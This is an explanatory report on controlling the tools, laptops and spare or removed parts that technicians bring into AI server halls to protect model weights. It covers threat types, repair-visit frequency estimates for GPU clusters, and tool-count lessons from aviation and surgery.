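# Controlling the tools, test equipment and spare parts that technicians and vendors bring into AI server halls

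## What is tool and equipment control, and what is it meant to prevent?

Tool and equipment control means deciding which objects people may carry into a protected area, recording what they bring, and checking what they take out. In an AI data center, that area is the server hall, the room that houses racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. While a model is training or running, the racks also hold its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model and the main thing a thief would want to copy.

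Tool and equipment control governs what people carry into and out of the server hall, while guards and badge readers control who may enter. People bring equipment in and out often because AI hardware breaks often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes failures that occur daily and sometimes hourly.

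### One repair visit, four flows

An ordinary repair might begin when a compute tray, the removable unit of a rack that holds several GPUs and their host processors, stops responding. The vendor sends a technician with a tool kit, a laptop and a replacement tray in a box. An escort, an authorized person who stays with a visitor and watches the work, walks the technician to the rack.

The technician plugs the laptop into the tray's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the board that staff normally use to monitor, restart and update the server remotely. Some sites would instead provide a crash cart, a trolley with a screen and keyboard for servers that staff can't reach over the network. The technician reads the fault log, slides out the failed tray, fits the new one, runs a test, and leaves with the kit, the laptop and the failed tray. The tray then goes back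 to its maker for replacement or analysis, which the industry calls a vendor return or RMA.

Four flows of objects crossed the doorway during that visit, and they need different checks:

- Tools go in and should all come out. The check is reconciliation: comparing what came back from the job with what went in, item by item.
- Diagnostic devices, such as laptops, testers and USB sticks, also go in and come out, but a count reveals little about them, because their contents can change in between. Many sites therefore prefer an issued device, one that the site itself owns, configures and stores.
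- New parts go in and stay. The site has to establish that each part is what its label claims.
- Removed parts go out and usually never return. Some are data-bearing parts, such as drives and firmware chips, which keep information after the power goes off. For these the site needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the item, where and when.

The term "maintenance tool" covers both tools and test equipment. It means any hardware or software that someone brings to a system to diagnose or repair it, from a screwdriver to a test laptop.

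### Five harms and the traces they leave

A visitor can leave behind a covert device, which security specialists call a hardware implant. The term also covers a genuine component that someone has altered for spying or tampering. Some implants are cheap. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the price of a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip at $180, and that of a USB drive that injects keystrokes at $80. It also describes how attackers posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and fitted keyloggers to its computers.

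A visitor brings in an implant of this kind with the tools or diagnostic devices. The count on the way out will show that it was left behind only if it was on the list of items going in. Otherwise, the only evidence is the implant itself or an unfamiliar entry in the server's log of attached hardware. A doctored cable swapped for an ordinary one is even harder to notice, because the same number of cables leave as arrived.

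Data can leave in a removed part, on a diagnostic laptop, or on a USB stick in a tool bag. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and covert transfer is difficult. Their size protects against a slow leak over a network, but much less against someone carrying out a drive, because one server drive can hold several terabytes.

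The evidence of data theft depends on the method. When a drive disappears on its way to destruction, the chain-of-custody record, if there is one, will show a gap. Copying the data leaves no drive missing, so the only trace may be in the server's logs.

The disposal route has failed in practice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones* (2025), a driver for Wisetek, a company that disposes of used IT equipment, stole and sold government phones, laptops and other devices that were due for destruction. By the time he was sentenced, the known scale had grown. *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft* (Staub, 2025) reported that thousands of devices had received little or no data destruction and that many of them were still unaccounted for.

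Someone can also swap a genuine part for an altered one. The altered part comes in with other new parts, and the tampering may happen long before the technician picks up the box. IAPS lists cables, cooling and power equipment among the things an attacker could alter before installation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recounts press reports from 2015 that the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices bound for Syria's telecommunications operator, put implants in them and sent them on.

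A swap leaves the least evidence at the door, because one tray goes in, one comes out, and the serial number on the label may be correct. In a US smuggling case, TechRadar reported charges against three Supermicro employees over an alleged scheme to move restricted AI servers to China using dummy boxes and fake labels. Jim Carroll, editor of *Converge! Network Digest*, noted prosecutors' allegation that dummy servers were used to get past audits and inspections. The alleged aim was export, and nobody has suggested that the servers carried implants, but an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels at a server hall would be open to the same trick. Opening the part provides better evidence, as does attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and firmware that another machine can check.

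Theft for resale is the most obvious of the five harms, and the market for stolen goods is growing. Fortune (2026) reported that cargo thefts fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, while the average value of a theft rose from around $200,000 to nearly $275,000. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks such thefts, told the magazine that AI servers and chips were increasingly attractive targets. These figures cover goods in transit, but a GPU stolen from a spares cage could presumably be sold to the same buyers.

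Spares and removed parts are the items exposed to theft, and their theft leaves good evidence, such as an empty slot, a missing serial number and often an online listing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipyard Contractor Sentenced to Prison* (2024) describes a civilian contractor who took 302 hard drives, two laptops and other equipment, worth $596,997.53 in all, from US Navy ships under maintenance. He sold stolen items on eBay, and the court ordered him to hand over the $2,584.98 he had received from those sales. Two of the drives held classified military communications, although they came from areas of the ships that were supposed to be declassified. A thief who only wants to resell hardware can therefore cause a data breach unintentionally.

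The last harm is malware that a worker carries in by accident, usually on a diagnostic device. No equipment goes missing or gets left behind, so the only evidence is digital, in files on the device and entries in the server's logs. Often, someone else planted the malware deliberately. The security firm ESET, cited by RAND, counted 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to reach networks with no outside connection. ESET suspected state actors were behind all of them, and many had run for years before anyone noticed. In 2008, the Agent.btz malware entered US Defense Department systems from a USB device that someone had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East.

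### Who might do it

Careless workers are probably the most common threat. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent, and Guo and Tomlinson also count unintentional exposure among the threats from employees and contractors. Another threat is thieves who want money and have no interest in the model.

A bribed or planted insider is more dangerous because someone else has chosen the target, possibly without the insider's knowledge. RAND stresses that a recruiter need not reveal who is asking or why, and can present a payment as a fee for trying out a new product. An intelligence service can also train a candidate before they apply for the job.

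State services can use all of these people, and can also create their own access. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the press account that RAND cites, the operation set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB device. That mechanic would have looked like any other at the door, so controls on objects have to work regardless of who is carrying them.

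It is hard to say how much of this happens in data centers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 61% of surveyed professionals now name physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. That figure reflects worry about break-ins and sabotage as well as smuggled devices. RAND found that almost 12% of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches had some physical element, using a loose definition of "physical". Neither figure counts maintenance visits separately.

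### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these threats in AI comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Two categories apply directly to repair visits. "Unauthorized physical access" ranges from planting portable devices to armed break-ins, and includes entry under cover of maintenance or cleaning work. "Supply chain attacks" covers the equipment an organization buys and the vendors it lets in. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. The table lists the levels, the scale of attack assumed at each (as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it), and the physical measures most relevant to objects people carry. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

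| Level | Attacker | Scale of one operation | Physical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Guards keep unauthorized people away from servers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Only authorized people enter; staff restrict and log visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and more access | Staff search the premises for unauthorized devices, for example monthly |
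| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No laptops, phones or USB sticks in or near the protected systems |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody interacts with the system alone; staff inspect equipment, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |

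The SL5 measure against working alone is a form of the two-person rule, which requires that no one be alone with the protected equipment.

RAND's security levels account for insiders only from SL3 upward. A site at SL2 keeps a visitor log, but its defenses are not designed to stop a dishonest technician. At SL4, the laptop from the repair visit could not be brought near the protected systems. At SL5, RAND puts security so far above uptime that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production failure. Routine repair, as most of the industry practices it, becomes impossible somewhere between SL3 and SL4.

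The levels are based on expert judgment, and RAND presents them as a rough guide rather than a standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also gave widely varying estimates of how feasible physical and supply-chain attacks are. In 2024 the researchers considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology, if they accept restricted physical access and other limits. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have drafted requirements for the level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

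### Deterring, detecting and reconstructing

A control on tools or parts can deter people from trying to tamper or steal, detect the act while an implant is still within reach or a drive is still in the building, or help investigators reconstruct afterwards who brought what to which rack. An unwatched camera may deter people and will help with reconstruction, but it won't detect the act as it happens. A tool count at the rack before the technician leaves detects a missing item within minutes. A list of serial numbers only helps with reconstruction until someone compares it with the parts at the door.

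The Navy thefts went on from November 2022 to August 2023, so whatever controls the ships had did not deter the contractor or stop him early. Investigators were more successful at reconstructing what he had done. They found his fingerprints on inner surfaces of the empty drive trays, which a person can touch only after removing the drive, and they traced eBay listings and a serial number to him. But of the 302 stolen drives, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that only 120 were recovered from his home.

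Deterrence works best on thieves and on insiders who fear prison. It does little to prevent carelessness, and a state service can pass the risk to someone else. RAND notes that a capable attacker can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself.

Reconstructing what happened is more useful for some harms than for others. Stolen hardware may be recovered, but copied weights will not be, and whoever holds them can run the model without restrictions. Only deterrence and detection at the time can prevent that loss. For a suspected implant, good records narrow the search. If they show which trays a visitor touched and on what day, staff can open those trays. Otherwise, staff have to suspect every rack the visitor could have reached.

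## How often must people open GPU servers, and what do they carry?

Most failures in a GPU cluster don't require anyone to enter the server hall, because software can detect the fault and restart the job. Someone has to go in when the hardware needs hands-on work, usually to replace a part. The number of these visits determines how much work it takes to control tools, laptops and spares.

### One failure, from alarm to vendor return

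When a GPU in a training job stops communicating with its neighbors, the first sign is often an XID, a numeric fault code that NVIDIA's driver writes to the server's log. Some faults produce no clear error. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes failed network cards that left a job hanging because a bug in the communication software hid the failure. Operators therefore monitor the job as well as the logs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that works out which GPU the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

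Control software then takes the suspect server out of the job, brings in a spare and restarts training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* described a product that isolates the fault and restarts the job without an engineer. Operators may remove more machines than necessary, because finding exactly which one is faulty would leave thousands of GPUs idle. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the system removed six machines from a hung job. Several days of stress tests showed that only two were defective, so technicians would have opened four healthy machines if they had gone straight to the racks.

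In 2020, Facebook described software that tried simple fixes first, then firmware upgrades and a fresh operating system, and opened a ticket for a technician only if those failed. The BMC is useful for remote tests and repairs because it works even when the server will not start. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta collects a network card's logs through both the server and the BMC and attaches them to the repair ticket. A technician who already has the logs has less reason to plug in a laptop. But the BMC can fail too. In one incident at Meta, a faulty network card cut it off completely, and staff had to pull the unit out of the rack.

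Nobody has entered the hall up to this point. Once the ticket is open, a technician takes tools and a spare to the rack, along with a crash cart or laptop if the BMC is unreachable. The technician may first reseat the part, which means pulling it out and pushing it back in, and replace it only if that doesn't help.

The retest is also remote, and the technician has to return only if it fails. The failed part leaves the hall with the technician or later, and may be kept in a storage cage before it goes back to the vendor.

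Data centers usually have time to check the people and equipment involved in a repair. Physical repairs at cloud data centers usually take days, though technicians complete some urgent ones in hours, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. Early warnings can add time. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from a ByteDance cluster to predict four types of GPU fault. The median warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the fault, but the models caught only 33% to 80% of the failures.

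### What technicians carry

Hong and colleagues, who are developing repair robots at Microsoft, describe how technicians repair a network link. The technician first reseats the transceiver, the plug-in module that converts between electrical and optical signals. If the link fails again, a technician responds to a new ticket by cleaning and inspecting the transceiver and the end of the fiber. If that doesn't work, technicians replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. They may therefore visit the same link several times, with different equipment each time.

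The table combines these steps with typical equipment for other repairs.

| Job | Tools and testers | Parts in | Parts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseat a card or transceiver | Hand tools, antistatic strap | None | None |
| Clean an optical link | Cleaning kit, inspection scope | Wipes and swabs | Used supplies |
| Replace a link | Cleaning kit, scope, light meter | Transceivers, fiber or copper cable, sometimes a network card or switch | The old parts |
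| Replace memory, a drive or a power supply | Screwdrivers, antistatic strap | The new part | The old part, which may hold data |
| Replace a GPU board or compute tray | Torque driver, lifting aid, laptop or crash cart | A board or whole tray | The failed board or tray |
| Repair liquid cooling | Leak tester, clamps, drip tray | Hoses, quick-disconnect fittings, seals, coolant | Old fittings, drained coolant |

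Many of these objects contain electronics. A transceiver reboots when it is reseated, which is partly why reseating works. An inspection scope may have a camera and storage, and some cables have transceivers built into their ends. A site that applies strict rules to laptops but treats everything else as simple hardware would overlook all of these.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3 for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That rate is about 40% lower, but the newer job still stops about nine times a day because it is twice as large.

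Other fleets differ in age and hardware, and their owners count different things. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a cluster of second-hand GPUs that are several generations old. In the table, NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its other devices.

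| Source | Fleet and period | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs at Meta | 678 interruptions, 78% of them hardware-related: 23% GPU memory, 18% PCIe devices, 7% GPU compute, 5% network switches and cables, 4% solid-state drives |
| Lablup | 504 GPUs, 55 days | 17 failures: 5 NVLink, 2 GPU memory, 2 GPUs that dropped off the server's bus, 2 unreachable machines, 1 GPU execution error, 5 others |
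| Cui and colleagues | 1,168 GPUs, 855 days | An NVLink error every 6.9 hours across the system |
| Sun and colleagues | More than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance | Maintenance tickets: 41% hardware, 13% facility or environment, 46% software |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 GPUs, one year | 58 incidents, 8 of them requiring a new part: 5 processors, 2 network cards, 1 GPU |

A new fleet can fail much more often than a mature one. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, a new design, was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that its diagnostic tools were poor. A new cluster is therefore likely to need more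 visits in its first months, and probably more vendor specialists with their own equipment.

Failures also cluster on particular machines. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server whose GPUs became detached three times in ten months. A dishonest technician assigned to such a machine would have a legitimate reason to keep going back to it.

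### Which failures lead to a visit

In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) separate failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Even a reset rarely requires a visit, because staff can do it remotely. In Lablup's classification, restarting the program clears a contained memory error, resetting the GPU clears an NVLink error, and rebooting the server brings back a GPU that has dropped off the bus. People have to intervene when a fault keeps returning. The Delta operators, for example, replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to swap a damaged row of memory for a spare one.

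Estimates of how many failures a restart can fix vary widely. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that retrying alone resolved 22.7% of failures, while removing machines resolved 32.5%. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the highest figure for automatic recovery, 89 of 99 failures in one deployment.

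These percentages describe what happened to the job, which can recover on a spare server while the broken server waits for a technician. *DumpsterCluster* is more useful here because it counts 8 replaced parts in 58 incidents, or 14%. The ByteDance figure of 32.5% is closer to an upper limit, since some of the removed machines were healthy. A reasonable guess is that between one in seven and one in three failures ends with someone replacing a part.

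### Visits per day in a 100,000-GPU cluster

If each replacement takes one visit, the calculation is simple:

**visits per day = number of units × yearly replacement rate ÷ 365**

Operators rarely publish how often they replace GPUs. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned research note, estimates the rate from the 148 Llama 3 interruptions that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs. If every one of those GPUs needed replacing, the yearly rate would be 148 ÷ 16,384 GPUs ÷ 54 days × 365, or 6.1%. The note's central estimate is 4%, which assumes that about half of GPU-related interruptions end in a replacement. *DumpsterCluster* reported a lower rate of roughly 1%, or one dead GPU out of 128 in a year, but a single failure is very weak evidence.

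| Case | Yearly replacement rate | Visits per day | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 4% | 11 | 4,000 |
| High | 6.1% | 16.7 | 6,100 |

The middle case rests on an unsigned note, which is weak evidence, but better-documented data from Meta give a similar number. Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day equal 0.84 per server per year. About 32% of these involved the GPU's processor, memory or cooling contact, which is a rate of 3.3% per GPU per year. Adding PCIe faults, some of which also involved GPUs, raises the rate to 5.2%. These rates include some faults that needed only a reset, but they leave out GPUs that failed outside the training job.

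As another check, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of IBM's servers, which used an older generation of hardware, crashed from hardware failures each month, and 5% in the worst case. At those rates, a cluster of 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 8 crashes a day, or 21 in the worst case. Hoffman and Smith (2026) use a round figure in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, writing that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs in the cluster above would have ten failures a day, which is in the same range as the estimate from IBM's rates.

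Eleven visits a day is therefore a reasonable working estimate for GPU replacements in a cluster of this size. That means a visit starts about every two hours if technicians work around the clock, or every 44 minutes if the site limits repairs to one eight-hour shift.

The true number could be higher. Salpekar and colleagues also state that a 100,000-GPU job fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, but their rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers implies only 29 a day. They do not explain the gap. If the higher number is right and the mix of faults is the same, there would be almost three times as many replacements.

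Replacing whole trays also means moving far more hardware than has failed. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,389 of these racks and contain 25,000 trays. If every GPU failure sends a tray out of the hall, 11 trays leave each day, carrying 33 working GPUs in total. The 4,000 trays removed each year would equal 16% of the cluster's trays, and each would take its host processors and firmware chips with it.

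### Cables, optics and cooling

Network repairs come on top of the 11 visits. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their first switch failed each month. For 100,000 links, that is 57 failures a month, or about two a day. Meta's data imply a similar number, since 5.3% of 29 daily interruptions is about 1.5. Both figures omit some failures, because Alibaba's excludes links between switches and Meta's includes only faults that stopped the job. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate based on a much higher failure rate, in which a 100,000-GPU cluster would see its first job failure in less than half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. With one link per GPU, that lifetime would mean 55 failed links a day, but the five years is an assumption.

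Two failed links a day can easily require more than two visits. Besides the repeat visits that Hong and colleagues describe, moving one cable can disturb its neighbors and cause new faults. Technicians may also arrive with the wrong part. Gupta and colleagues compared repairs of two network cards in Meta's general-purpose servers, one designed by Meta and one bought from a vendor. Automated diagnosis found the right cause in 49% of cases for Meta's card and 31% for the vendor's. Reseating fixed 63% of the faults it was tried on for Meta's card and 39% for the vendor's. Only 2.9% of repairs to Meta's card and 6.7% of repairs to the vendor's ended in a swap. GPU servers may behave differently, but the comparison shows a weakness in the formula, because opening a server counts as a visit for security purposes even if the technician replaces nothing.

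There is little data on cooling work. Only three of the 678 interruptions at Meta involved system cooling or the thermal contact and sensors on a GPU. In a hall with 29 interruptions a day, the same share would be roughly one a week. A liquid-cooled hall will have more cooling visits than this, because the Meta figures cover only unexpected interruptions and leave out planned work such as changing filters or topping up coolant.

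### Who does the work

The operator's staff usually handle simple jobs. At IBM, they replaced failed memory modules, while the vendor repaired or replaced most of the failed GPU boards and the switches connecting them. If the work is divided this way, most of the 11 daily visits would involve a vendor, either at the rack or in handling the failed hardware afterwards.

If the operator rents its space, the landlord's staff may reseat cables, swap drives and let other technicians in. A developer that rents whole servers has even less control over who opens them. The developers of the Beam model, for instance, relied on their cloud provider to fix the power faults that caused most of their node failures.

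Server makers send field engineers or hire local subcontractors, whom the operator may never have met. Specialist contractors often handle cabling and cooling. The chip maker tends to get involved when a fault is new or hard to explain. At Lablup's site, five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system and needed each other's data to find a storage bottleneck. Sharing data remotely is much safer than bringing five companies to the rack, but some faults will still require their specialists in person.

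Warranty terms often decide which of these people does the repair. During the warranty, the maker normally supplies the new part, wants the failed one back, and sets conditions on who may do the work. Contracts commonly let customers replace drives, memory and power supplies, but reserve GPU boards and liquid-cooled parts for certified technicians. An operator that opens a reserved part may lose its coverage. To use its own vetted staff, it has to get them certified, keep spares on site and negotiate the right to do the work, preferably before it buys the servers.

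Operators allowed to make repairs without the vendor also need the skills to do so. *DumpsterCluster* warns that buyers of unsupported hardware must develop their own repair expertise or accept replacing more devices. Meta took on even more work when it designed its own network card, because its engineers also had to write, test and fix the firmware. Average repair time fell from 198 hours to 126, but few operators have enough servers and engineers to justify that effort.

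## How are tools issued and counted, and how often do the counts fail?

Technicians and vendors take tools into the hall on each repair visit, and the site has to know that the same tools came out. Aviation has the most experience with this, because a tool forgotten in an aircraft can wreck an engine. The US Air Force's rules on tools, in *Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2026), have the stated aims of preventing damage from stray objects and reducing costs. Security is not a stated aim, so a data center that copies these rules has to ask how well each would work against someone trying to get around it.

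### From sign-out to return

The system starts with a fixed kit in which every tool has its own place in the tray, usually a cut-out in its shape. No cut-out may hold more than one item, so a missing tool leaves a visible gap. Pieces too small to engrave, such as drill bits, go in a container marked with their number. The container also counts as a piece, so a set of nine Allen keys is ten items. A signed paper copy of the inventory travels with the kit.

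Each kit has a nine-character code, and the first four characters identify the base, unit and workshop. The tools inside are marked with a shorter version of the code, so anyone who finds a stray screwdriver can tell which kit it is missing from.

A named person signs for the kit and is accountable for it until it is back in the tool room. Someone else must sign it back in. In a server hall, the sign-out record would include the repair ticket and the rack. Air Force mechanics may not bring personal tools, even a pocketknife or a small flashlight. Outside specialists sometimes have to bring their own. Tyndall Air Force Base's *Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2025) requires factory representatives who do so to follow the same control procedures as everyone else. A data center could put the same requirement in its vendor contracts.

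The user visually checks the kit when receiving it, after each job, before anyone starts an engine or operates other equipment after maintenance, and when returning it. If one mechanic hands a kit to another at the aircraft, the two count it together and record the transfer. Tool room staff account for every kit at the start and end of each shift but need not open kits on the shelf. At Tyndall, a kit may stay out for one shift, or 16 hours at most, unless a supervisor approves longer. Staff fully audit every kit at least once a year, checking the condition of the tools, their markings and the accuracy of the list.

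If a tool is missing, the procedure is:

1. The person who notices searches the immediate area and, if that fails, tells a supervisor.
2. Staff enter a red X in the records of every aircraft the tool might be in, which keeps those aircraft out of service.
3. A wider search begins. If the tool may have fallen somewhere inaccessible, staff look for it with a borescope (a camera on a thin tube) or by methods such as X-ray.
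4. Only maintenance supervisors or more senior staff may call off the search and clear the red X.

Keeping equipment out of use over a missing tool can be expensive. Air Force Times' *Tinker cracks down on tool checkouts after lapses lead to impounded aircraft* (2018) reports that a maintenance group in Oklahoma impounded two aircraft over lost tools, although the lapses had caused no mishap. The equivalent in a server hall is to keep the repair ticket open and the server out of use until someone finds the tool or a manager accepts the loss. That should cost much less than grounding an aircraft, since a spare server has usually taken over the work already.

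### Where to keep the kits

A site can make up a kit for each job, keep standard kits permanently in the hall, or add electronics to either arrangement.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kit made up for each job | The list is short, and the technician carries nothing the job doesn't need | Someone has to pack and check every kit, and each list is different |
| Standard kit kept in the hall | Tools rarely cross the doorway, and the layout is always the same | People in the hall could tamper with it between jobs |
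| Electronic cabinet | It logs who took which tool and when | It detects an empty slot but cannot show where the tool is |
| Radio tags on tools | Staff can search for a lost tool with a reader | Metal racks can block the signal, and a tag can come off |

Standard kits in a locked cabinet inside the hall are probably the best choice for routine repairs. Most jobs in a GPU cluster need the same few tools, and a tool that never leaves the hall can't carry data out. Less common work, such as repairing a coolant line, would still need a kit made up for the job, and vendors will sometimes need special tools that the site doesn't own.

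Permanent kits can be neglected because nobody issues them at a counter. The Department of the Air Force applies the same counting rules to kits kept outside the tool room and generally requires staff to lock them. It also forbids issuing single tools from a kit that goes out to jobs. If a technician borrows one screwdriver from a cabinet kit, the next user has to explain why it is missing.

### Two failures in aviation

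In December 2023, mechanics in Los Angeles left a 1.25-meter nylon rod in an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380. They had used it to turn the compressor by hand during a borescope inspection. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Foreign object debris event involving Airbus A380, VH-OQI* (2024) gives a detailed timeline.

The mechanic who had signed for the rod left work at 1 p.m. on the first day, with the job unfinished. The supervising engineer told a colleague to leave the tools at the aircraft for the afternoon shift, so nobody on that shift signed for them. At 3 p.m. the tool store ran its daily report, which listed the rod as not returned. In the evening, two people looked into the engine inlet, one of them without a flashlight, and neither saw the rod. Another engineer noticed the report entry and phoned the mechanic who had signed for the rod. The mechanic said it had still been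 in use at 1 p.m. The engineer told the tool store and took no further action.

The report still listed the rod on the second and third days. Hours before departure, the operations manager reminded the engineer responsible for releasing the aircraft that the lost-tool procedure had to be completed first. The engineer thought the missing tool was a larger one that nobody could have overlooked on the aircraft, and signed the release without opening the report. The A380 made 34 flights, totaling almost 294 hours, before mechanics found the rod on January 1, 2024. It had not damaged the engine.

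The count showed within hours that the rod was missing, but the lost-tool procedure failed because nobody started it while the aircraft was on the ground. The supervising engineer filed a missing-tool report on December 10, after returning from days off. The aircraft came back to Los Angeles the next day, but nobody searched it. On December 27, engineers in Sydney asked their tool store to remove the report because it was interfering with the aircraft's release paperwork. The next day the store changed the rod's status to "Ready for Issue", while the rod was still in the engine. Staff in Los Angeles then marked it as quarantined.

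Data center staff under pressure to return GPUs to a training job could easily do the same. A site can make this harder by setting its ticketing software to keep a repair ticket open until every item is accounted for, and by letting only someone outside the repair team override that setting.

The second case happened at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona in March 2023. Three maintainers had fitted a small part to an F-35's fuel line and needed to run the engine to check for leaks. Two of them counted the tools. The third then inspected the engine inlet with a flashlight, put it down on the inlet's edge, climbed into the cockpit and started the engine, which sucked the flashlight in. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* puts the damage at $3.9 million.

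The count failed here because the maintainers did it before they last used a tool instead of after. The investigators also found confusion over who should count. They read the Air Force rule as assigning the count to whoever had signed out the kit, but local custom assigned it to the person running the engine. Two maintainers each believed that the flashlight was accounted for. A second count showed that it was missing, but only after the engine run.

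Server technicians could make this mistake by counting their tools, then taking a flashlight for a last look at the cables behind the tray. The final count has to come after the last time anyone reaches into the rack, and the procedure should name who does the count.

### Error rates from surgery

Investigations like these explain how a count fails, but not how often. Better figures come from surgery, where operating teams routinely count instruments and sponges (pads of gauze) before and after use, and researchers have studied the results.

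*Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments*, a review, describes a study by Egorova and colleagues of 153,263 operations. Counts disagreed in about 1,060 operations, or about one in 145. An item had been left in a patient in 22 cases, of which the count detected 17 and missed five. Only 1.6% of the discrepancies therefore involved an item left in a patient.

*Counts are good but not enough, study finds*, a trade summary of the same study, reports that the counts identified 77% of retained items but prevented only 54%. Applied to 22 cases, those percentages imply that in about five the count correctly showed a discrepancy but the team still left the item behind, much as happened with the A380. Discrepancies were more common in long operations, late in the day, and when more nursing teams took part. A repair that runs across a shift change has similar weaknesses.

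The frequency of count discrepancies depends heavily on who records them. Observers who watched 148 surgical operations saw 29 discrepancies in 19 of them, or one operation in eight. This rate is higher than the one Egorova and colleagues found, most likely because they used final counts from a reporting system, while the observers also noted errors that the team corrected on the spot. A data center that relies on technicians to report their own miscounts will probably record only a small share of them.

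For security, the most worrying errors are counts that staff record as correct when an item is missing. *Retained surgical sponges* examined 319 sponges left in patients between 2012 and 2017. Staff had done a count in 247 of those cases and recorded it as correct in 199 (81%). Greenberg, Diaz-Flores and colleagues (2008), in *Bar-coding Surgical Sponges To Improve Safety*, cite earlier studies with figures of 72% to 88%. *Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient* reports a much lower figure among 120 cases in which staff suspected a missing item while the patient was still in the operating room. Staff wrongly considered the count normal in 22 of them (18%).

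These percentages are compatible because the high ones cover only items that got past every check, while the low one includes items that the count caught. If an investigator finds a tool in a rack weeks after a repair, the log will therefore probably show a correct count, which is weak evidence that the technician on that job did not leave the tool there.

### What bar codes changed

Greenberg and colleagues ran a randomized trial of 300 surgical operations, funded by the company that made the scanning system. All the sponges carried a printed code, but only half of the teams scanned them as well as counting by hand. The teams with scanners detected 32 sponge discrepancies and the others 13. Scanning increased the time spent counting sponges from 2.4 to 5.3 minutes per operation, and teams stopped using the scanner in five operations because they were short of time.

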